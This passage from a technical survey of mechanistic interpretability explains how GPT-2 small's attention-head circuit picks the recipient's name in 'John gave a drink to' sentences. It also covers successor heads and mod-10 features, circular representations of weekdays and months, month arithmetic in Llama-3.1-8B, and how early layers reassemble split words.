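I(X; C) is how much knowing an item's cluster narrows down which item it is. For eight items in two clusters of four, this is 1 bit, and for eight clusters of one item it is 3 bits. The clusters from models had lower values of L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression while people keep richer distinctions. But k-means minimises the spread of vectors around their cluster centres, which is the second term of L, so it would be surprising if human categories scored lower on that term, whatever the model's vectors were like.

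The results on typical and atypical members don't depend on the clustering. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, and checked whether more typical items had higher similarities. If so, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. In the embedding tables, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models that, like GPT-2, predict the next token. The correlation was generally even lower in the layers that separated the categories best. So these models group robins and penguins together much as people do, but the distance from "bird" is a very weak indicator of which is the better example.

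Shani and colleagues infer that the models lack the graded structure of human categories. This goes somewhat beyond what they measured. The similarity between two vectors combines everything the words have in common, including how often they occur and in what kinds of text, so a model could represent typicality along particular directions without it showing in the overall similarity.

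## How GPT-2 small works out who received the drink

Most readers would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small also prefers "Mary" to "John". Linking words by category cannot explain this preference, because both names are in the text and belong to the same category, so an attention head that responded to names in general would treat them alike. To choose between them, the model has to use the fact that "John" occurs twice.

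In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order, and compared the logits of the recipient's name and the giver's name in each sentence. Across 100,000 sentences, the recipient's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the recipient's name about 35 times as probable as the giver's. The recipient's logit was the higher of the two in 99.3% of sentences. The average probability of the recipient's name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

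### Working back from the answer

For each sentence, Wang and colleagues made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the model has no basis for choosing. They then used path patching, a version of activation patching that copies one head's output from the run on the second sentence into the run on the first, but only along its direct route to a chosen later part of the model. If the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrinks, that route carried information the model needs.

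The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the early layers. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order they operate.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
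| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
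| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | Replace the name movers after ablation |

### Detecting the repeated name

The model detects the repeated "John" by two routes. In the first, the duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first. Two of these heads, L0H1 and L3H0, also attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in sequences of random tokens, so they respond to any repeated token, not just repeated names.

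The second route works as in the waxwing example. Previous-token heads, including L4H11, mark "went" as following "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". Normally this would make "went" more likely to come next, but here later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" occurred earlier and where it occurred.

### Suppressing it

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John" and copy information that the earlier heads wrote there. Their output changes the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this output with output from the three-name sentences, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

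The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name to avoid or the position where that name first appeared. To test these possibilities separately, Wang and colleagues took the output of all four heads from other sentences and copied it into the original run. This table shows an example sentence for each of the six conditions, and the last column gives the average logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John").

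| Sentence that supplies the heads' output | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went …, John gave | John | Second | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice went …, Bob gave | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
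| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. The results roughly fit the formula

logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0.

The row with Bob and Alice is the best evidence of abstraction. Neither name occurs in the sentence about Mary and John, yet the copied output switches the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". The output must therefore carry something like "the first of the two names is the repeated one", in a form that works for other names. But this information is very simple. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because taking the output from sentences with extra words at the start made no difference.

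### Copying the other name

With "John" suppressed, the name movers give an average of 0.59 of their attention to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names directly through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers would copy "John" in the same way if they attended to it, which is why giving the S-inhibition heads false information is enough to reverse the answer.

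The two negative name movers instead lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers were surprised that ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, although only four closely resemble the originals. They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

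Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain the apparent backup differently. They vary the strength of a signal in steps instead of only removing it. A true backup would do little until the signal was nearly gone and then switch on, whereas a head that always opposes the signal would change in proportion to it. In GPT-2 small's circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test changed in proportion, and all seven were already opposing the name movers before any ablation. Removing the name movers also removes what these heads oppose, so their opposition shrinks, which looks like repair. The term "backup" then describes what happens after ablation, but is misleading about what such heads normally do.

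### More than association, less than the scene

A model could do well on this task without abstraction. If one head lowered the logit of each earlier name in proportion to how often that name had occurred, the model would predict "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of abstraction. Patching provides the evidence that GPT-2 small does more than associate or count words, by showing that it uses the position of the repeated name separately from the name itself.

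The procedure finds the name that occurs only once. Nothing in it represents giving, drinks or people, so it falls well short of understanding who gave what to whom. It works equally well on another template, in which Mary and John have a long argument "and afterwards John said to".

Wang and colleagues used this to predict a mistake. They added a sentence that repeats the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The extra sentence doesn't change who receives it, but the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John, the model made this mistake in 0.4% of cases.

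The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names in a fixed sentence, but it may leave out much of what the model does with the rest of the sentence, including some of what it understands about the scene. Wang and colleagues compared only two names, so their circuit doesn't explain why the model expects a name at all. They also replaced ablated heads' outputs with averages over sentences from the same template, which preserves whatever the heads contribute in every such sentence, for example in response to "gave".

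### How much of the behaviour the circuit covers

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit. One of them, faithfulness, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the whole model's. But a 13-head version that left out the negative and backup name movers was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone cannot identify the right circuit.

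Completeness is a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike even after one removes the same heads from both. They did when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers chose heads one by one to make the results diverge, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit must therefore be missing parts that can affect the model's choice.

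The third test, minimality, is whether every head is needed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, once suitable other heads had been removed. For some of the backup heads, the change was barely more than 1%.

The MLP layers stayed active in all these tests, and the task depends on them. Ablating the first one reversed the model's preference. Ablating any other MLP layer alone did little, but ablating the other eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Ablating so many layers at once may exaggerate their importance, but attention cannot be the whole explanation, even for a task that relies so heavily on moving information between words.

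### When both names occur twice

If the model removes every repeated name, it should have no name left to choose when both are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding a second mention of Mary, for instance "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. A harder version also included "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice. They used 200 sentences of each kind and measured the logit difference as before.

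| Mentions of Mary and John | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| 2 and 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 and 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still preferred "Mary" on average, though less strongly. Neither removing all repeated names nor counting them can explain this. With three Marys and two Johns, counting would favour "John".

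The original circuit did even better than the model, which is a flaw because the circuit is meant to explain the model. Nainani and colleagues found that the cause was the ablation procedure, which cut every connection into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so the repetition of "Mary" could not affect them. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model, but gives more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

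Repeating the path patching on the new sentences identified the same 26 heads. The circuit needed only 10 connections beyond the original 110 for the second "Mary", and another 10 for the third. The enlarged circuits kept about 77% of the model's logit difference.

The description of the heads and their separate roles is therefore still accurate, but the three-step rule is too simple. Both repeated names trigger suppression, and other tendencies determine which name the model predicts. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the whole model. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, probably because L2H2 strongly favours the first name in the sentence.

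### Is there only one circuit?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether other parts of GPT-2 could do the same task. They trained a program to select a small set of connections, with everything else set to zero, and then to find another set with as little overlap as possible. GPT-2 produced the right name every time with each of two sets, which had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sets. Across 20 searches, the average accuracy was 99.6%, but only 11 connections were in all 20 sets.

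Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is causally relevant but none is the sole mechanism. They also argue that the circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backups, which become active only after an ablation. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. When either of the two sets was removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, even though it still contained over 90% of the other set. If the other set could do the task independently, the model should have done better.

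The smallest set they found has three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. But L10H7 is one of Wang's negative name movers, which normally make the right answer less likely, so a set of connections that can do the task need not be how the model does it.

This is probably because the head's keys receive no input, which makes them identical at every position and forces the head to spread its attention evenly over the text. The head lowers the logits of the names it attends to, so it lowers "John", which appears twice, about twice as much as "Mary". The three connections therefore solve the task by counting how often each name appears, in a state that the intact model never enters.

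None of the three is essential to the whole model, which was still at least 99.8% accurate with any one of them removed. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from their search, it failed on the full task but succeeded on each order of names separately. But with the order fixed, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit doesn't need to detect repetition.

Uniqueness also depends on how much of the model's behavior a circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that two circuits could overlap by as little as 6% if they only had to choose the right name. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the lowest overlap was 34%.

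In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from one sentence to another, make the model give the first sentence's answer. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while in each of the other five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. A stricter threshold raised the number to three in some of those five. The details of Wang's circuit therefore describe one trained model and not how a transformer must do the task.

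### The sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong

A circuit that explains how a model chooses should also explain its wrong choices. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) had GPT-2 small continue 300 sentences and counted a failure whenever the first word it added was not the recipient's name. The model got the name right in 79.7% of the sentences. Most of the failures were in sentences where someone gave "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, but on only 19 of the other 255.

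A sparse autoencoder did not explain the effect of "the keys". One feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, was 56 times as active on failures as on successes, but ablating it lowered accuracy on the "keys" sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier could predict failures from the model's ordinary vectors just as well as from the top 100 features. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of sentences, the effect of "the keys" persisted, with failure rates of 75% to 93%, but a different feature usually ranked highest.

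These failures are not comparable with Wang's 0.7%, because any word other than the recipient's name counts as a failure here. "The keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car", so the model may have failed on many of these sentences without ranking the wrong name above the right one. Those failures would come from not predicting a name, which Wang's comparison of two names doesn't measure.

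Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked only at which of the two names the model preferred. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model in 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the right name. Among sentences with equally narrow margins, the rates were 94.9% and 14.8%, so the tendency of errors to be close calls does not fully explain the difference. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

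Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts and restored 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors. Simply biasing the circuit towards the giver's name reproduced 20.4%, so the restored heads carry information about which sentences the model will get wrong.

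Much of that information comes from the object. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The restored heads pass on information about "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads do with the repeated name. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had not. Replacing the information about the object with information from "snack" corrected 107 of them. When Zhang and colleagues held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

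They did not establish which property of the object matters, but its influence mostly goes through the heads that Wang and colleagues identified. Copying only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit's name movers produced the model's wrong answer in 120 of the 137 cases. The original account of these heads holds even when the model is wrong, although repetition is not the only thing that affects the heads.

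## Months, weekdays and numbers as positions in an order

In the names task, GPT-2 small passes on the repeated name and the position where it first appeared as separate pieces of information. A model may similarly separate an item from its position in lists with a fixed order. If it continues "January, February" with "March" and "one, two" with "three", it could have memorised two unrelated lists, or it could represent "February" and "two" partly in the same way, as the second item in an order. Studying head L1H5 cannot show which is true, because that head ignores order.

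### Heads that output the next item

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that turn an item into the one after it, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They used eight lists: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", weekdays, months, letters, and abbreviated weekdays and months. For each item, they calculated what a head would output if it attended to nothing else:

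token → embedding → first MLP layer → the head's value and output matrices → a score for every token

A head gets "Monday" right if it scores "Tuesday" higher than all the other weekdays, and it counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the items right. The researchers found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model (GPT-2 Large has none). In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next-best head.

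A single head could still treat the eight lists separately. To find out, Gould and colleagues tried to split each token's vector, as it leaves the first MLP layer, into two parts:

vector for "February" ≈ part for "second in a list" + part for "months"

They trained two linear maps to extract these parts, then added the position part of one token to the list part of another and checked which token the sum stood for. The sum stood for the right token in every pair held out from training, though the tokens in those pairs had probably appeared in other combinations during training. Roman numerals were a harder test because the training data had none. Adding the position part of "VI" to the list part of "January" gave "June", and nearly all the other combinations were right too, except those with I, V and X, which are also letters. V is the 22nd letter of the alphabet, and adding its position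 part to the list part of "1" gave "22".

The split worked less well when the researchers passed the combined vectors through L12H0. The head produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. Some of its outputs were themselves Roman numerals, so the position part must have kept some information about the list it came from.

### The last digit

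V combined with "January" gave "February", and V combined with "first" gave "second". This makes sense if the lists mainly share the last digit of a position, since 22 ends in 2.

Gould and colleagues found other evidence of this with sparse autoencoders. For each numeral, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numerals with the same last digit tended to share this feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals ending in a given digit had the same one. They called these ten features mod-10 features, after the remainder when a number is divided by 10. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve".

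A probe trained to read the last digit from the vectors of numerals gave similar results. It was right for 94 of 102 words and Roman numerals that were not in its training data, including 10 of the 12 months but only 4 of the 7 weekdays. A probe for the remainder after division by 12, which would suit a calendar better, got only 8 months right, and one for division by 7 got no weekdays right. Pythia-1.4B therefore seems to represent "February" more as something that ends in 2 than as the second of twelve.

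The features also allow a kind of arithmetic. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 and added the feature for 7:

vector for "fifth" − k × (feature for 5) + k × (feature for 7)

Here k is how far the vector for "fifth" extends in the direction of the feature for 5. L12H0 output "eighth" for the new vector, as it should if that vector behaves like "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

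The edits worked much less well when they lowered the digit. L12H0 favours items later than its input over earlier ones, which the mod-10 features do not explain. In two-thirds of the downward edits to the numbers 20 to 29, the answer came out ten too high. The features could not steer weekdays or letters. The arithmetic is thus causal evidence of something shared by numerals, number words, ordinals and, less reliably, months, but not by every ordered sequence.

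L12H0 matters in ordinary text too. In all 64 numbered-list passages the researchers collected, it raised the score of the next number more than any other head did. It also helps complete acronyms, so "successor head" describes only part of what it does.

### What the three tasks share in GPT-2 small

Lan and colleagues independently found a successor head in GPT-2 small. For each of their three tasks (numerals, number words and months), they removed parts of the model one at a time, as long as the rest kept at least 80% of the original logit difference. They then tested each resulting circuit on the other two tasks. The table shows the percentage of the whole model's logit difference that each circuit kept.

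| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| For numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| For number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| For months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| For the names task | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The names circuit includes every MLP layer, so its failure shows that the MLP layers cannot continue a list without the right heads. The number-word circuit contains all but one of the heads in the numeral circuit and does well on all three tasks. The months circuit does poorly on numerals and number words, so it must lack parts that those tasks need. One difference is head L1H5, which is important for numerals and number words but not for months.

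Four heads were important in all three circuits. One, the duplicate-token head L0H1, probably responds to repeated words in the prompts, such as "born in", rather than to order. The other three seem to work in sequence. L4H4 links items that are in order, L7H11 carries information about them to the last position, and L9H1 attends to the latest item.

L9H1 is GPT-2 small's successor head. Lan and colleagues counted a success when the next item was among the head's top five output tokens. L9H1 scored 87.37% for numerals from 1 to 97 and 90.63% for number words, while the average head scored about 3% on each. But it did not output months. For 31.25% of months, it instead gave the next ordinal, such as "third" for "February", and no other head did this.

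This test is stricter than the one Gould and colleagues used, which compares months only with other months. A head can pass their test even if it ranks hundreds of other tokens above every month.

Removing L9H1 from the months circuit nevertheless reduced performance by 43%, compared with 35% for numerals and 28% for number words. The head may therefore supply a position in the order that a later part, most likely the MLP in the same layer, turns into a month. When the researchers converted the vectors at each layer directly into token scores, the right answer usually ranked first only after this MLP. Removing the MLP reduced performance by more than 90% on every task. Lan and colleagues concluded that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next item and that L9H1 may only reinforce it.

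They found a similar arrangement in Llama-2-7B, where the successor head is L20H17. They tested three sets of 80 to 90 heads that the model uses to continue lists. Ablating any one set made the model fail on 92% to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it could otherwise do, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated 100 random heads. Removing so many heads is an imprecise test, but the result suggests that continuing a list and doing arithmetic use some of the same components.

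The arrangement is not universal. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave lists of numbers, ordinals, weekdays and months to three models with about a billion active parameters each. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively to the latest item, as a successor head should. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 81 in OLMo 1B, but only 2 in OLMoE. OLMoE was trained on similar data to OLMo but uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Ablating its previous-token heads lowered its accuracy by 58 points. However, Xu chose the heads by where they attended, not by what they output, so OLMoE could have a successor head that this search missed.

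Shared heads are also only indirect evidence of a shared representation. A head that copies the latest item to the end of the text would be useful for every list, even if the model represented "February" and "two" in completely different ways.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, unlike numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some models represent this cycle directly. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder, which finds single directions, would need many similar features to cover a two-dimensional pattern. So they grouped the features by similarity, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group placed the weekdays in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and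 for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

The researchers picked these circles out by eye, but they also scored 1,000 groups automatically. The score was high when a two-dimensional pattern could not be split into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The three groups from GPT-2 small ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

A circle represents relations that a set of separate categories leaves out. If the twelve months were just twelve categories, "February" would be no closer to "March" than to "September". Suppose instead that month number m sits at an angle of 30 × m degrees on a circle of radius 1, at the point

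(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

If the months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart. December is next to January, whereas on a straight line they would be at opposite ends. Adding six months is half a turn from any starting month. August is at 240°, so half a turn takes it to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February. If the months were separate categories, a model would have to learn the answer for each of the 144 combinations of a month and a number of months from 1 to 12.

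To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays right (of 49) | Months right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right, so GPT-2 cannot do the task, even though it has the circles. The researchers therefore intervened only in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the word "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the other day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle and much less on its distance from the centre.

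### Why the circles form, and what lies between the days

The same circle of months appears in models simpler than transformers. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found it in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia that learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that whenever this holds for a cycle, the embeddings must vary as sines and cosines around it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including those that relate musical chords.

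The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words also varies with the season, and those words' links to individual months are enough to put the months in order. Associations between words can produce an ordered structure that no single pair of words contains. So finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it, as GPT-2's failure at the task already suggested.

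The space between two days on the circle doesn't seem to mean much either. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's vector for "Monday" slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

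They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction they had derived from "early" and "late", which lies outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

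Uncertainty between two days does not produce vectors at angles between them either. For a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that moving a vector around such a circle changes a model's behaviour smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found this only when they changed the vectors close to the output. In layer 2, the behaviour changed in steps, little near each day and rapidly between days.

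This corrects the claim about continuous time but leaves the order of the days intact. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday for the model to represent, so an accurate representation of the week would need seven ordered states.

### Adding months as if they were numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Turning the circle would require a separate procedure for each cycle, because half a turn is six months in a year but three and a half days in a week.

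The researchers first searched for small sets of directions in the model's vectors that they could copy from one question to another with predictable effects on the answer. At the last position in the text, the starting month and the number of months to add were separately available until the MLP in layer 18, after which the answer was available instead. The same happened with weekdays, hours and plain sums. No circle for the answer appeared reliably at that position until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the model to have found the answer by rotating that circle.

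They then copied these internal states between different kinds of question. Copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", whichever month the question originally asked about. For months, these transfers worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. Over 60% of these transfers gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March.

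In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, do most of this computation. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The 28 include all the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for months and weekdays. Different groups of them track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and not in cycles of 7 or 12, which would suit weekdays and months. One neuron responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June.

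This fits the mod-10 features in Pythia-1.4B, and perhaps also the ordinals that GPT-2 small's L9H1 produces when given a month. It doesn't contradict the intervention results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word for the starting day or month. Llama probably reads the starting month from its circle, converts it to a number and does the addition elsewhere.

The transfers are strong evidence of abstraction across categories. The state for 14 is largely the same whether it comes from two numerals or from a numeral and a month, and it determines the output in both settings. We would not expect a system that only linked months with other months to produce a number that works in a sum. Gould and colleagues showed something similar for single words, but their shared features failed for weekdays, which Llama's addition includes.

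The categories here have quantity in common, which is a narrow kind of abstraction. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. Llama-3.1-8B does badly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, so it doesn't seem to have a general procedure for cycles. It often goes wrong when converting the total to a month. For example, it answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly. But when the researchers copied the internal states from month questions it had got wrong into plain sums, 63% of the transfers produced the correct total.

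## Whether models stay within single tokens

Llama-3.1-8B's internal state for 14 does not belong to any one token. Ordinary words are a broader test of the claim that discrete input confines a model to discrete pieces, because tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The splits also vary by model. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens in Claude but five in Gemini and Grok.

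When a word is split into several tokens, models usually combine them in the early layers into a vector for the whole word, at the position of its last token. Researchers call this detokenization.

### How early layers assemble a word

The first step is association in the ordinary sense. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) read it directly from GPT-2's weights. They split each attention score in layer 0 into terms for the tokens and terms for their positions. The token terms show which earlier token a head favours for a given current token. Heads L0H4 and L0H7 both give "sap" their highest score for "iens", which completes "sapiens", and L0H4 favours "Liber" for "tarian". L0H7 also links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position terms are higher for nearby tokens, so these heads mostly link adjacent tokens.

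Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated what attention and the MLP each contribute to a model's representation of a word. They split words that the model's tokenizer keeps whole. Llama-2-7b reassembles some of these words much better than others. Given "po" and "or", it produces nearly the same late-layer vector as for the single token "poor", but it largely fails to turn "err" and "or" into "error". Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring information about that piece to the second position.

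Busigin and Pinter therefore copied the attention output of layer 1 at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and repeated this for thousands of similar pairs. On average, this moved the late-layer vector 53% of the way to the one the successful split produced. They also tested pairs of splits with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which doesn't. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention delivers information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.

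The same attention patch closed only 6% of the gap for ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Attention and the MLP played the same distinct roles in all 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, including GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. A description of reading that mentions only attention therefore omits the MLP's role in putting a word together.

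### Whether the result is a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the assembled vector stands for the word. They split single-token words at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the entry in Llama-2-7b's embedding table closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15, that entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they added a typing error instead, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

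Most words that a tokenizer splits have no entry in the table, so Kaplan and colleagues needed another test for them. They took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it, as if it were a single token, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may never form a single vector for some of these words, or it may form one that doesn't work as input.

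To check whether the model was only recognising pieces that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last piece, but only 61% using the vector at the piece before it. Familiar combinations should have helped in both places, so the difference suggests that the model registers when a word is complete.

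The model also uses the full name it reconstructs from the pieces of a split word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Ablating the few MLP outputs that pointed to the country's full name, in about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy to 41%. Ablating the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%.

Feucht and colleagues found what seems to be another part of this process. They trained probes to identify the token at each position, and the tokens just before it, from the model's vectors. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers called this erasure, but more likely the information about the tokens changes into a form that the probes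 cannot read, since Kaplan's team got the same model to write out all of a word's tokens from a single vector of this kind.

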